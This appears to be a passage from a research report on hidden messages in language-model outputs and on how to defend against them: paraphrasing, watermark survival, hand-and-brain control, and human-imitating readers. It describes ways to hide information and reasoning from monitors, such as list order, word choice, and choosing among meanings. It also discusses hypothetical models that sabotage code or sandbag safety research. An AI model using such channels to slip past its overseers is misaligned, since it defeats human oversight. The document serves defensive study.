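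Roger and Greenblatt tried two other estimates. One treats each bit of the message as a separate channel, and the other counts how many bits the decoder got wrong, which would correctly assign 5 bits in this example. The choice of estimate made little difference to their results, so the formula's failure to count partial recovery was probably not a serious problem for these schemes.

All three estimates depend on the decoder, however, which may recover much less information about the message than the paraphrased text contains. The scratchpad decoder had to guess what scheme the encoder had invented, so some messages may have survived the paraphrase without this decoder finding them. A receiver who had agreed on a scheme with the sender in advance would not have to guess it.

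An average of 2 bits can also be misleading for a scheme that sends 30 bits at a time. By the formula, a 30-bit scheme with a capacity of 2 bits delivers about 8% of its messages intact. A sender that needs to leak one six-character password and can try many times would succeed fairly soon.

### Codes that nobody tried

The limit of 3 bits per kilobyte applies only to the schemes in the study, so a sender with a better scheme could exceed it. Roger and Greenblatt suggest that their schemes might be stronger than a model's own, for example because their encoder and decoder could share a secret seed and run long computations. But they concede that a future model, after long training, might find codes based on irregularities of language that people don't know about.

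In one of their examples, a user asked about the benefits of exercise, and Llama 2 listed ten. The context-aware paraphrase reworded every entry but kept all ten in the original order. Ten items can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, so the order alone could carry up to 21.8 bits of a hidden message. Some orders would look unnatural, but a sender that used only one in a thousand could still send more than 11 bits. None of the six schemes used list order.

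Roger and Greenblatt also assumed that developers would train the paraphraser after the sender's parameters were fixed. They therefore left out schemes that exploited weaknesses this training would remove, including adversarial inputs and text structures that GPT-3.5 Turbo happened not to rewrite. They didn't do this training themselves.

A weak paraphraser also can't safely change some texts. It may detect that the choice of a large prime number in a cryptographic program could hide a message, but be unable to produce another suitable prime. In a large program, it may be unable to determine whether swapping two commands would break anything. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising the sender for unusual choices, so that it has to take its prime from a standard library and use the textbook example when explaining a concept.

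A stronger paraphraser would handle such texts better, but it may be harder to trust. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), a paper on how much reasoning a model can do without writing anything legible, notes that a weak paraphraser might miss important things, while a copy of the suspect model might collude with the original. Information about the code can partly make up for a paraphraser's lack of ability. In tests of messages carried by concepts, *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) reports about ten times as many bit errors when the paraphraser knew the sender's strategy, although in practice a warden usually won't know it.

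### Watermarks after a rewrite

Watermark designers have produced many more measurements. They usually set a detector's threshold so that it flags a small, fixed share of unmarked texts, then measure how many watermarked texts it still flags after paraphrasing.

How much of a watermark paraphrasing removes depends heavily on the paraphraser. Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026), in *SemField*, tested 14 watermarks on 500 news texts from each of three small models, with a false alarm rate of 1%. One watermark, KGW, makes a model favour a secretly chosen part of its vocabulary. The detector found KGW in 99.6% of the original texts written by Qwen3-1.7B. It found KGW in 80% after paraphrasing by Pegasus, which rewrites one sentence at a time, and in 45% after DIPPER, which can also change the order of the text. It found KGW in only 11% after a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrote each text as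 a whole, with instructions to avoid the original words.

Watermarks that depend on the meaning of whole sentences survived this last rewrite much better, but some designs can still be fragile. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *AliMark* that GPT-3.5 usually split or merged some sentences when it paraphrased a text. This badly damaged SemStamp, a watermark in which the signal in each sentence depends on the sentence before it.

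A paraphrase stays close to its original. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) measured similarity on a scale where unrelated texts score about 0 and identical texts score 1. Paraphrases scored 0.63 against their originals, while two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13 against each other. *OpenMarkX* (2025) found that paraphrasing each text three times in a row with the same model removed more of the signal than paraphrasing it once.

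| Source | Watermark | Who rewrote the text | Detected after rewriting | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumma and colleagues | KGW, SynthID and EXP, which act on word choice | Qwen3.8-27B | 4–11% (two models) | 1% |
| Gumma and colleagues | SAMark, the best earlier one based on meaning | Qwen3.8-27B | 60–67% | 1% |
| Gumma and colleagues | SemField-PL, their own | Qwen3.8-27B | 66–76% | 1% |
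| Li and colleagues | SemStamp | GPT-3.5 | 22%, down from 91% | 5% |
| *WoE Wrote It?* | Its own, on two models | Qwen2.5-7B | 35% and 57% | At most 1.1% |
| *OpenMarkX* | A KGW variant and its own | Qwen3.5-9B, once | 25% and 32% | 1% |
| *OpenMarkX* | The same two | Qwen3.5-9B, three times | 12% and 17% | 1% |

Figures from different studies are hard to compare, and comparisons within a single study are more reliable. Gumma and colleagues and Li and colleagues both tested KGW on text by the model OPT-1.3B, with prompts from the same large collection of web pages, and both paraphrased with Pegasus. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detection rate was 72% in one study and 1% in the other. The gap is probably due to different settings, such as how strongly the watermark pushed the model towards its favoured words.

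A strong rewrite removes most, but not all, of the information a wording-based watermark carries. To convert detection rates into bits, suppose a sender watermarks half of its texts at random and the receiver sees only whether the detector flags each one. With a false alarm rate of 1%, each text conveys about 0.04 bits at a detection rate of 11% and about half a bit at 76%. The receiver could learn somewhat more from the detector's exact score.

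Some watermarks carry a longer message, such as one identifying the user who requested the text. These more closely resemble the hidden channels in this report, and most of them survive paraphrasing poorly. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) tested several schemes that hide 32 bits while changing the text very little. After a paraphrase by GPT-5 mini, the decoders got barely more than half of the bits right, about as many as guessing would. Changing one word in ten was enough to stop them from recovering any complete message.

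*MirrorMark* (2026) reports similar results for schemes that hide 36 bits in 400 tokens. After paraphrasing, the decoders got between 51% and 62% of the bits right, although the detector could often still tell that there was a watermark. If errors are independent and equally likely at every position, the whole text carries about 1.6 bits at 62% accuracy and almost none at 51%. These results are close to what Roger and Greenblatt found with much older models.

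*WeaveMark* (2026) is an exception. It spreads a 16-bit message over 200 tokens with an error-correcting code, and this redundancy let its decoder reliably recover messages after paraphrasing by DIPPER. Two hundred tokens of English take up roughly a kilobyte, so the message rate is several times the 3 bits per kilobyte in Roger and Greenblatt's headline result. However, DIPPER is fairly weak at removing watermarks. In tests by Gumma and colleagues, it left several times as many KGW watermarks detectable as the large Qwen model did.

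Summarising the text, or translating it into another language and back, did far more damage to WeaveMark than cutting it short or pasting it into other text. The summary result is particularly relevant here because the human-like reader's responses are usually closer to a summary than to a full paraphrase. A summary has fewer words that could preserve an error-correcting code, and its writer has less reason to follow the original sentence by sentence.

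### Do models hide reasoning in their wording?

In all of these experiments, researchers planted a message and then tried to recover it, so the results don't show whether models hide information in their wording without being asked. Fabien Roger looked for evidence of this in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025). A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought, or scratchpad, before it answers. It might, for example, use a numbered list to record one intermediate result and a bulleted list to record another, then use the difference later.

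Roger took 10,000 scratchpads in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved maths problems correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased them, following rules that made the style more uniform. Roger then trained two copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, which had not yet learned to reason in this way. He trained one to imitate the original scratchpads and their final answers, and the other to imitate the paraphrased versions. If some of the reasoning had depended on the exact wording, the copy trained on paraphrases should have solved fewer problems.

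Roger tested both copies on 1,500 problems from a benchmark called MATH. The copy trained on paraphrases scored about 1.4 percentage points lower, with a sampling error of about 1 point for each score. Reasoning itself raised scores by more than 50 points. Models he trained to leave the scratchpad empty did poorly, as did models he trained to fill it by counting from 1 to 3,000, so the scratchpad didn't help merely by giving the model more time to compute.

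The paraphrases were not very faithful. In one sample, the model correctly calculated that the cosecant of 330° is −2, then wrote that it wanted to double-check. The paraphrase replaced that remark with "This is wrong." Such changes hardly hurt performance, which suggests that the exact phrasing of these remarks mattered little.

The wording could still have carried hidden information despite the small gap, because a paraphraser can translate a code instead of destroying it. If it turns every numbered list into a bulleted one and every bulleted list into plain sentences, a model can learn the new code as easily as the old one. The paraphraser removes the code only if it gives both lists the same form or picks a form at random. Roger tried to do this by using the style rules and having the paraphraser choose its words partly at random. After looking at the results, he thought it very likely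 that the paraphraser had broken at least a fifth of the links between wording and later reasoning. On that assumption, hidden reasoning could account for at most five times the observed gap, or about 7 points.

This bound is rough, because the one-fifth is a judgement and the calculation assumes that the loss grows in proportion to the number of broken links. Roger points out that a small part of the visible reasoning might produce most of the 50-point benefit, which would make the comparison of 7 points with 50 less reassuring. He also says that a gap of 5 points in a future model would worry him a lot, since most of its reasoning might then be hidden.

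In one variation, Roger had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase the scratchpads in separate pieces. This made their style less consistent, which should disrupt a code more. Accuracy was slightly lower than when Claude paraphrased whole scratchpads. But Roger had removed whole-scratchpad paraphrases that were more than 25% longer or shorter than the original, and he didn't do this for the pieces, so the comparison isn't exact. In another test, on a weaker base model, deleting 5% of the words at random reduced accuracy slightly and deleting 20% reduced it a lot. The deletions may have damaged a fragile code, or the model may just have learned poorly from text with missing words.

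A more direct test would paraphrase each paragraph while the model is still reasoning, so that the model never uses its own wording. Roger tried a preliminary version, but just asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, with no paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy by 7 points. Any loss from paraphrasing would have been hard to tell apart from the effect of the unfamiliar format.

Maths was a sensible place to look, because companies train models heavily on it and reasoning helps a great deal. But the model had plenty of room to write and no obvious reason to hide how it solved a problem. A model has a stronger incentive to hide its reasoning if developers punish it for stating certain thoughts openly. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* reports that Anthropic ran the same kind of test on this later model, and that training on paraphrased scratchpads again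 didn't reduce performance.

The unchanged performance after paraphrasing is good evidence that these models didn't need a code hidden in their wording to solve the problems, but it is much weaker evidence that their texts contained no hidden information. A model could hide a message to another model in the synonyms it chooses for a proof. Removing that message would leave the score the same, because the message has no effect on whether the proof is correct.

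The timing of the paraphrase also matters. Roger and Greenblatt proposed paraphrasing a long chain of thought at several points, so that only a few hidden bits could pass from each part to the next. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* explains that if paraphrasing happens too rarely, a model could do a lot of reasoning in code and then state its conclusion in plain language. The paraphrase would destroy the coded steps but preserve the conclusion. The human-like reader has the same weakness, because it receives the text only after the sender has finished. It could keep the coded steps from reaching anyone else, but the sender would already have used them to decide what to say.

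## Messages carried by meaning rather than wording

Suppose someone asks an AI system what to cook for dinner, and sixteen recipes would suit them equally well. The system recommends leek soup. A flatmate who reads the recommendation and is then asked what's for dinner will say "leek soup", and so will a model that imitates the flatmate perfectly. But if the system and a receiver numbered the sixteen recipes in advance, that answer also gives the receiver a number from 0 to 15, which is a 4-bit message (log₂ 16 = 4).

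The imitation worked as intended. The flatmate noticed which recipe the system chose and lacked only the numbered list. A human-like reader filters out details that people ignore, but people pay attention to what they are about to eat. This result is consistent with the theorem of Motwani and colleagues, under which the information that survives an ideal paraphrase is at most the entropy of the meaning, H(S), which here is the full 4 bits.

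How much of the message gets through depends on the reply. "Thanks, I'll start cooking at six" reveals nothing about the recipe. "We're out of leeks" gives the receiver 3 bits if only two of the sixteen recipes need leeks. At 4 bits per dinner, a sender could pass on a 256-bit encryption key in 64 days.

The user could stop the leak by accepting only replies that are the same for all sixteen recipes, but those replies would not help with the shopping. People who rely on the reader usually need its response to depend on the content of the text, which the sender controls.

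### A reporter that is useful to a second AI

A system that reports facts has less freedom in what it says than one that recommends dinner from sixteen acceptable recipes. Entrants in the Alignment Research Center's early 2022 contest had to work out how much freedom remains when a system reports facts and how to reduce it.

The contest was about a vault with a diamond in it. An AI system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and rigs the camera, the video looks normal, but the predictor's internal state may still contain the information that the diamond is gone. Entrants had to find a way to train a reporter, which reads that internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The obvious method, rewarding answers that match a human's on videos a human can judge, also gives full reward to a reporter that has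 learned only to say what a human viewer would believe. That reporter will call the diamond safe whenever a rigged video looks convincing.

The Center calls this a human simulator, and entrants were trying to avoid it. The human-like reader is deliberately built as one because the filter needs a reader that misses whatever a person would miss, even though this is a serious fault in a burglar alarm.

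Sixteen of the prize-winning entries, including one by Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, rewarded the reporter for being useful to a second AI. In the most common version, the second AI sees the reporter's answers and has to guess the predictor's internal activations. If the video looks the same with and without the diamond, a human simulator gives the same answers in both cases, so its answers should help less than true ones.

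Rewarding the reporter just for varied answers would not work, because the reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers and describe any situation that fits the video. The hope was that such answers would be useless to a second AI with limited computing power, because it couldn't recover the predictor's state from them.

The simple objection is that this reward also encourages steganography. The reporter can hide information in its phrasing. When humans can't settle a question, it can also choose its answer by a convention that the second AI learns. If the diamond is safe in 95% of cases, an honest yes or no carries only 0.29 bits, while an answer in an arbitrary code can carry a full bit. The coded answers could therefore be more useful to the second AI than the truth. The Center considered such channels "essentially always available" and gave only an honourable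 mention to proposals that these channels defeated.

One of the two main fixes entrants offered was to limit the information in the phrasing, much as a human-like reader would if it had to choose its reply from a short list.

The other repair was to require the answers to be consistent with each other. A reporter that can answer ten unrelated yes-or-no questions freely can send 10 bits. If the answers have to form a coherent account of what happened in the vault, and only 16 accounts are coherent, it can send at most 4. It also has to find a coherent account that encodes the right message, which may take a lot of computation. The Center thought this extra difficulty was the promising part.

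The harder objection is that a reporter may be able to do this computation. It would encode its message in its choice of which possible burglary to describe, as in the recipe example with the choice of soup. It would choose from all the situations a human would consider possible given the video, picking each about as often as the human would expect it. Each account would be coherent and plausible.

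The Center's own example is a question about what is happening on the dark side of the moon, which is easy to avoid asking. Tampering is much harder to deal with, because once a human suspects that someone has rigged the camera, they can no longer tell from the video who came in, when they came or what they took. Whether there was any tampering is also uncertain, so the reporter could use its answer to that question as part of the code. This objection assumes that a model could encode information this way efficiently. The Center considered that a substantive extra assumption, so it gave prizes to proposals that only this objection defeated.

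A human-like reader has no special protection against such a sender. If a person would believe the coherent account and repeat it, a model that imitates people would repeat it too.

Alex Turner's *ELK Proposal* makes more ambitious use of a human imitator. The predictor must run part of its computation through a simulated human whose parameters stay fixed. An encoder translates the predictor's state into the simulated human's state of mind, the simulated human thinks for a while, and a decoder translates the result back. Turner hoped that this thinking would help the predictor only if the encoder conveyed the situation truthfully.

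Turner accepted a counterexample from Evan Hubinger. The encoder might show the simulated human extra footage from imaginary cameras. This footage would be accurate in training, but a thief could later fool the imaginary cameras too. Leo Gao suggested another problem, in which the encoder plants the right answers in the simulated human's mind and uses the rest of that mind to store its own calculations. Turner thought there was a 90% chance that every simple design has a counterexample.

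Gao's problem wouldn't arise with the human-like reader, as long as its internal state stays hidden from everyone downstream.

### Six ways to mark a loan application

Anwar and colleagues tested how well paraphrasing removes one bit hidden in a text's format, wording or meaning. They used made-up loan applications in which the right answer was always to accept English applicants and reject Welsh ones. Income, expenses and other financial details predicted this answer only about 70% of the time, so a model needed to know the applicant's nationality to do better.

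The researchers fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks. The first was to summarize an application in a way that signalled the applicant's nationality without mentioning it. The second was to read such a summary and decide whether to accept the applicant. They repeated this for six ways of signalling nationality. Before any paraphrasing, the model made the right decision every time with all six.

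The original version of the same Qwen model then paraphrased 1,000 new summaries for each kind of mark, using two prompts:

- The mild prompt was an adaptation of the one that Fabien Roger wrote for maths scratchpads. It asked for a uniform style and told the paraphraser to keep every detail and not to shorten the text.
- The aggressive prompt told the paraphraser to disrupt every possible hidden channel, including formatting, word choice, sentence structure and unusual characters, while preserving the content.

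| What marks the nationality | Right decisions after mild paraphrase | Right decisions after aggressive paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrases that kept the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% | 88% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% | 88% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% | 76% |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% | 84% |
| A neutral summary, or a sceptical memo that invents missing information | 100% | 95% | 81% |
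| The same facts in a good or bad light | 100% | 100% | 86% |

The last two marks are in the meaning, and neither prompt had much effect on them. For example, one summary might treat an applicant's education as a sign of earning potential, and another as a sign of being overqualified. A faithful paraphraser has to preserve that judgement. If errors were equally common for both nationalities, even the 95% in the table would mean that about 0.7 of the original bit survived.

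The mild prompt also failed against some very crude codes. It did not change the capitals in the headings, and it reliably broke only the code based on active and passive voice.

The 38% score for "employment" and "job" suggests that some information survived in reversed form, because a decision unrelated to nationality would be right about half the time. The paraphraser may often have replaced each word with the other. A receiver who knew this could reverse the decisions and be right 62% of the time, which amounts to about 0.04 bits per summary.

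The aggressive prompt damaged the content. A language model compared 100 summaries of each kind with their paraphrases and judged that the aggressive prompt preserved the content in 84% of cases overall, against 97% for the mild one. Some errors were serious. One paraphrase turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount, and another turned 12 years into "a decade and a half". Paraphrases also replaced exact figures with vague phrases such as "more than $11,000".

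To test whether such errors affected decisions, the team had a model judge 2,000 summaries with no hidden mark. Its overall accuracy fell from 69% to 66% after the summaries were aggressively paraphrased. Among applicants it should have rejected, accuracy fell further, from 67% to 59%, because the vaguer summaries often left out the bad news. A human-like reader could introduce the same kind of error, since people round numbers too.

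The results also make Roger's scratchpad experiment less reassuring, because a code carried by the meaning of the text could have survived the paraphrase. A large drop in performance would also have been ambiguous, since the paraphraser might have damaged ordinary reasoning.

The exact percentages may not hold in other settings. The researchers planted these marks, and codes that arise during ordinary training may be noisier and easier to break. Loan summaries also leave a lot of room for different judgements. Maths leaves less, but a model still chooses which method to try first.

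### Measuring a message without a clean sample

Most methods of detecting steganography compare a suspicious text with a sample of clean text. This is circular for a model's written reasoning, because collecting a clean sample requires already knowing which texts are clean. Using a sample from another model doesn't help much, since normal reasoning varies a lot between models.

Even a clean sample wouldn't expose a system that recommends each of the sixteen recipes as often as it normally would.

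The steganographic gap that Anwar and colleagues introduced doesn't require such a sample, because it measures only how much more a text helps the Receiver, who knows the code, than the Sentinel, who doesn't.

In the loan experiment, the Sentinel was a model trained on 1,500 summaries with no hidden mark. The gap ranged from 27 to 52 percentage points across the six kinds of mark. After aggressive paraphrasing, it fell from 48 to 42 points for the sceptical memos and rose slightly from 28 to 30 points for the good or bad light. So the gap correctly showed that both codes had survived.

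The measure depends on how well each reader performs. With the capitalised headings, the gap was at first 52 points because the Sentinel was unfamiliar with the style of those summaries and scored only 48%. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, it scored 65%, and most of the excess gap disappeared. The gap could also be too small if a Receiver that knows about the test does badly on purpose.

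The Sentinel could be a person who reads the summaries or a model that approximates human understanding. The gap between its performance and the Receiver's would then measure how much decision-relevant information a text contains that people can't use. A human-imitating reader may be better suited to this role than to filtering. It would probably do worse than the Receiver on summaries that present the facts favourably or unfavourably, and the gap would reveal the code. If it were used as a filter, it would respond to the unfavourable summary by recommending that the applicant be rejected, as a person might, and so pass on the hidden bit.

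The gap can also miss a harmful message if all readers respond to it in the same way. In another version of the loan task, the team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train a smaller Qwen model to summarise applications. It learned to write negatively about English applicants, whom this version always rejected, and positively about Welsh ones. When the team redacted nationality from the application, both the trained model and an untrained Sentinel predicted the loan decision from the summary with 88% accuracy. The gap was not positive, so by this definition there was no steganography.

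Neither model could recover the applicant's nationality from these summaries. A human loan officer would probably also have rejected the applicants with gloomy summaries, without knowing that the summaries were gloomy because of nationality, and a faithful imitation of the officer would do the same.

A rewriter can also expose a code instead of deleting it. The team trained a model to solve coin-tossing puzzles while writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter paraphraser to shrink the gap between how useful the reasoning was to the Receiver and to the Sentinel, with a penalty whenever its rewriting changed the Receiver's answer. The paraphraser learned to make the reasoning useful to the Sentinel as well, which almost eliminated the gap. This is promising for meaning channels because it doesn't require removing the meaning. But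 the training needs a Receiver and a task with known answers, and a warden who faces an unknown code may have neither.

### Taking the choice away from the sender

The user can defeat the dinner code by asking for all sixteen recipes and rolling a sixteen-sided die to pick one. The manager could do the same with the reports if there were a list of all 64 possible ones. The user must keep the list of recipes private, because its order could carry up to 44 bits.

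Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues, in *Hand and Brain*, apply a similar remedy to language models. They study messages hidden in what a model chooses to do, such as which method it uses to solve a problem or what kind of story it writes. They built four test systems:

- Math chooses among ways of solving hard competition problems. It is a synthetic model, which let the researchers measure the channel's capacity exactly.
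- Perspective chooses the point of view of a summary.
- Code chooses which algorithm to use in a Python program.
- Writing chooses the narrative mode of a short story.

The last three are 7-billion-parameter Qwen models that the team fine-tuned to make these choices according to a hidden message. Paraphrasing did not remove the message in any case where the researchers could measure the result.

Their defence pairs a strong but untrusted model, the brain, with a small trusted model, the hand. Whenever the brain could go in several directions, the hand writes the first few tokens of the next passage and the brain continues from there. If the hand begins a solution with "Let's draw a diagram", the brain has to go on with a diagram, even if its code called for something else. The hand must not have seen the secret, so that its choices can't depend on it.

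In the Math system, the defence cut the capacity from 2.13 bits per decision to 0.08, while the system still got 96% of its tasks right. Without the defence, the sender had about as much freedom as a choice among four or five equally likely methods would give it. Sending a 256-bit key would take about 120 decisions without the defence and 3,200 with it. The result held for four different hands and for five ways of deciding when two solutions count as the same method.

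The results for the three fine-tuned models are less informative. Krzyzanowski and colleagues report that the defence caused errors in the hidden bits and reduced accuracy only slightly. But much of the hidden information can get through despite some errors. If the defence flips one bit in ten, a sender that uses error correction can still get 0.53 bits through for each bit it sends. The error rate would have to be 50% to block the information completely.

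The hand has to be able to choose a sensible direction, which is easier for a recipe or a short story than for a factual report. If the hand began the status report by blaming the network when the network was fine, the brain would have to either contradict that opening or continue with a false report.

The hand would complement a human-like reader well where the choices are free. It would select which recipe the system recommends, and the reader's reply would discard most of the wording. The remaining leak would come from facts available only to the sender and from any wording the reader repeats.

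### Hidden plans and steady biases

A model can pursue some hidden aims without sending a hidden message. In *Some thoughts on protecting against LLM steganography*, Thane Ruthenis and Daniel Kokotajlo argued about whether paraphrasing a model's reasoning would still stop the model from secretly working towards a goal of its own. In the design they discussed, one model reasons in writing, a paraphraser rewrites the reasoning, and another model writes the final answer.

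Ruthenis began by arguing that paraphrasing would hardly help once models become capable enough. As a model reads its own reasoning, each phrase puts it in some state X with respect to its assigned task and some state Y with respect to its hidden goal. Ten bits of text can pick out one of 1,024 possible states X and, at the same time, one of 1,024 possible states Y. The paraphraser reduces the information in the text, which limits both kinds of thinking equally, and the model could compensate by writing more.

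Ruthenis added that a goal stored in the model's parameters is present regardless of what the text contains. The text doesn't have to carry any information to pass such a goal from one reasoning step to the next.

Kokotajlo replied by separating a steady bias from hidden planning. If a misaligned model tries less hard at safety research, its written reasoning may consist of sensible ideas that lead nowhere. Kokotajlo agreed from the start that a paraphraser does nothing about this. But a model that wants to put a subtle flaw into a program, and doesn't yet know of one, has to plan. It must think of possible flaws, test them and improve them, and each step depends on the last.

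A language model produces each token in a single run through its network, called a forward pass, which allows only a limited number of consecutive steps. To carry out a longer computation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Hidden planning therefore needs a way to hide these results in the text.

In Kokotajlo's example, writing good code takes 100 steps of reasoning and writing secretly flawed code takes 300. Without a paraphraser, the model can write what looks like an honest but unlucky attempt at good code and hide its reasoning about the secretly flawed code in the phrasing. If each step has between 10 and 100 equivalent phrasings, the phrasing can carry 3.3 to 6.6 bits per step, or roughly 1,000 to 2,000 bits over 300 steps.

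Ruthenis was not persuaded at first, arguing that if the model learns to treat all phrasings of "I need to design unit tests" alike for its assigned task, it could learn to do the same for its hidden goal. Every phrasing could then also mean that the model should sabotage the tests.

Kokotajlo answered that this ties the two trains of thought together. If the idea of writing tests always stands for some step in the secret plan, the model can take that step only when writing tests would look natural. No paraphraser could stop a model that had already finished both trains of thought from matching them up one to one. But the model hasn't finished them, because it is reasoning in order to discover the flaw. Kokotajlo admitted he was at the limits of his understanding here and offered this last point as an intuition.

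It changed Ruthenis's mind. Ruthenis compared paraphrased reasoning to a model writing only a row of dots after every problem. The extra tokens give the model more room for parallel calculations, but they can't carry a result from one step to the next because the dots are always the same. For a hidden plan, paraphrased reasoning would work much like those dots. Ruthenis concluded that the paraphraser does force all the scheming into a single forward pass.

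That conclusion is probably too strong, because the content of the visible reasoning also leaves room for choice. A model that can choose which method to try next, or which example to work through, can encode hidden results in those choices, and a faithful paraphraser will preserve them. The Math system's 2.13 bits per decision suggest how much room there might be. That is much less than 100 phrasings per step would provide, and Kokotajlo is right that the visible reasoning still has to look like an honest attempt. So a paraphraser should make long hidden plans considerably harder, but not impossible.

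A human-like reader that sees only the finished text doesn't interrupt the planning, and it is no better than a paraphraser at stopping a steady bias. Suppose the dinner system always recommends whichever suitable recipe uses a particular brand of stock cube. The flatmate and the model that imitates the flatmate will both report each recommendation accurately. If the system would recommend the same dishes whatever the secret, the mutual information between secret and reply is zero, but the recommendations still lead the household to buy that brand.

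## Does learning to respond like a human make a model miss what humans miss?

The argument for yes is that if managers reply the same way whether the status report says "began" or "started", a model that imitates them perfectly will too, so the receiver will learn nothing about the hidden GO from its reply.

This argument is strong because it covers even codes that nobody has thought of. It applies to list order, punctuation and any other detail that doesn't affect how people reply. A paraphraser, by contrast, has to change each feature that might carry a code.

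But the argument assumes perfect imitation. To judge a real model, one needs to know how much an imperfect imitator can leak.

### A bound on the leak

Let q(r|x) be the probability that the reader gives response r to text x, and let h(r|s) be the probability that a person gives it, where s is the meaning of the text. Writing h this way assumes that people's replies depend only on meaning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far q is from h for a given text:

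KL(q‖h) = Σ q(r|x) log₂ (q(r|x)/h(r|s)),

where the sum runs over all responses. This is the relative entropy that Cachin used to define secure steganography. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the reader sometimes gives a response that no person would ever give.

The bound is

I(M;R|S) ≤ the average of KL(q‖h) over the sender's texts.

The left-hand side is the information that the response gives about the hidden message to someone who already knows the meaning of the text. In other words, it is the leak from the wording channel. The proof has two steps:

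1. The message can affect the response only through the text. The data processing inequality, applied to texts with the same meaning, therefore gives I(M;R|S) ≤ I(X;R|S).
2. Let q̄(r|s) be the reader's average response distribution over all the wordings that the sender uses for meaning s. Then I(X;R|S) equals the average of KL(q‖q̄). The average of KL(q‖h) equals this plus the average of KL(q̄‖h), which is never negative. So I(X;R|S) is at most the average of KL(q‖h).

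For example, take the reader that answers yes 55% of the time after "began" and 45% of the time after "started", and suppose people answer yes 60% of the time after either word. If the sender uses both words equally often, the average of KL(q‖h) is 0.037 bits, but the reader's answer leaks only 0.007 bits about the word. The rest of the divergence comes from the reader answering yes too rarely overall, which reveals nothing about the word.

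Adding the meaning channel gives I(M;R) ≤ H(S) + the average of KL(q‖h). A reader with a very small average divergence is therefore almost as good as the ideal reader. For the longer status report, it would let through little more than the 6 bits of meaning.

If people's replies do vary with the wording, for instance because they echo it, even a perfect imitator leaks as much as people do.

### Why a low training loss is not enough

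Training minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(h‖q), because the average penalty on human replies equals this divergence plus the entropy of those replies. The divergence is large if people often give replies to which the model assigns low probability, but it barely changes if the model sometimes gives replies that people never would.

Consider a reader model that imitates people perfectly 99% of the time and writes out the full hidden message the other 1%. KL(h‖q) is log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.015 bits, however long the message is. KL(q‖h) is infinite. If the message is a 256-bit key, the leak averages 2.56 bits per reply, and the receiver waits about a hundred replies for the whole key. Ordinary training does not reward this behavior, but a low loss does not rule it out.

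Some training methods minimise the divergence in the direction the bound requires. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used one of them for a different purpose. In this method, a student model writes text and a teacher model supplies its probabilities for every possible next token. People can't supply such probabilities. Developers could train the teacher on human replies, but the student would also learn the teacher's mistakes.

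The other problem is that training measures the divergence on the training texts, while the leak depends on the divergence on the sender's texts. Suppose, for illustration, that KL(q‖h), which is the right direction, averages 0.01 bits over the training texts, and that the sender is at most 1,000 times as likely to write any given text as the training collection was to contain it. The average over the sender's texts can then be as high as 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 bits, so the bound guarantees only that the wording leaks no more than 10 bits per response. At that rate, 26 responses could carry a 256-bit key.

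In the worst case, the reader would imitate people perfectly on 999 out of 1,000 training texts and diverge from them by 10 bits on the remaining one, and the sender would write only texts of that kind.

A long text can easily reach a factor of 1,000. If a sender makes 40 independent word choices and each is 1.2 times as likely as in the training texts, the whole text is about 1,500 times as likely. If the sender writes texts that could never have appeared in training, the factor is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. A sender might also search for adversarial inputs, texts on which the reader diverges from humans.

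Developers can measure part of the leak without knowing how people would respond, because I(X;R|S) depends only on the reader and the sender's choice of wordings. They could give the reader many rewordings of the same report, record its response probabilities for each one, and compare them with the average. This would be much cheaper than collecting human replies, but it would test only the kinds of rewording that someone thought to try, losing one of the main advantages of imitation.

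### How well trained models imitate people

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, the best-known model trained on human behaviour. Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. As in the proposal, the loss applied only to the human responses. These were mostly choices between a few options rather than written replies, and nobody tested Centaur as a filter for hidden messages.

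Centaur predicted new participants' choices well. Its average penalty was about 0.63 bits per choice, compared with 0.84 for the original Llama and 0.81 for models that psychologists designed for the experiments.

Some evidence suggests that Centaur shares people's weaknesses. In one study, participants predicted moves in economic games better when the player was a person than when it was an artificial agent. Centaur showed the same pattern, with 64% accuracy for human moves and 35% for the artificial agent's. But Science (2025) reported critics' objections that Centaur recalls too many digits and responds with superhuman speed. The digit recall is a bad sign for the proposal, because people miss messages spread across a text partly because their memory is limited.

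The most encouraging result comes from *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026). Oh and Gobet trained 14 models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on the same data as Centaur. In one experiment, participants repeatedly saw three objects and picked the odd one out. The choices were independent, so the order of a participant's earlier trials should not help predict the next answer. When Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier trials in 50 different ways, the fine-tuned models' predictions hardly changed. In a second experiment, where each offer depended on the participant's previous answer, shuffling did change the predictions.

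So these models ignored order where it didn't affect people's answers, without being told to. The proposal depends on this, because the order of a list can carry a hidden message. But this was the only suitable experiment with independent trials, and nobody was choosing the order to exploit the models.

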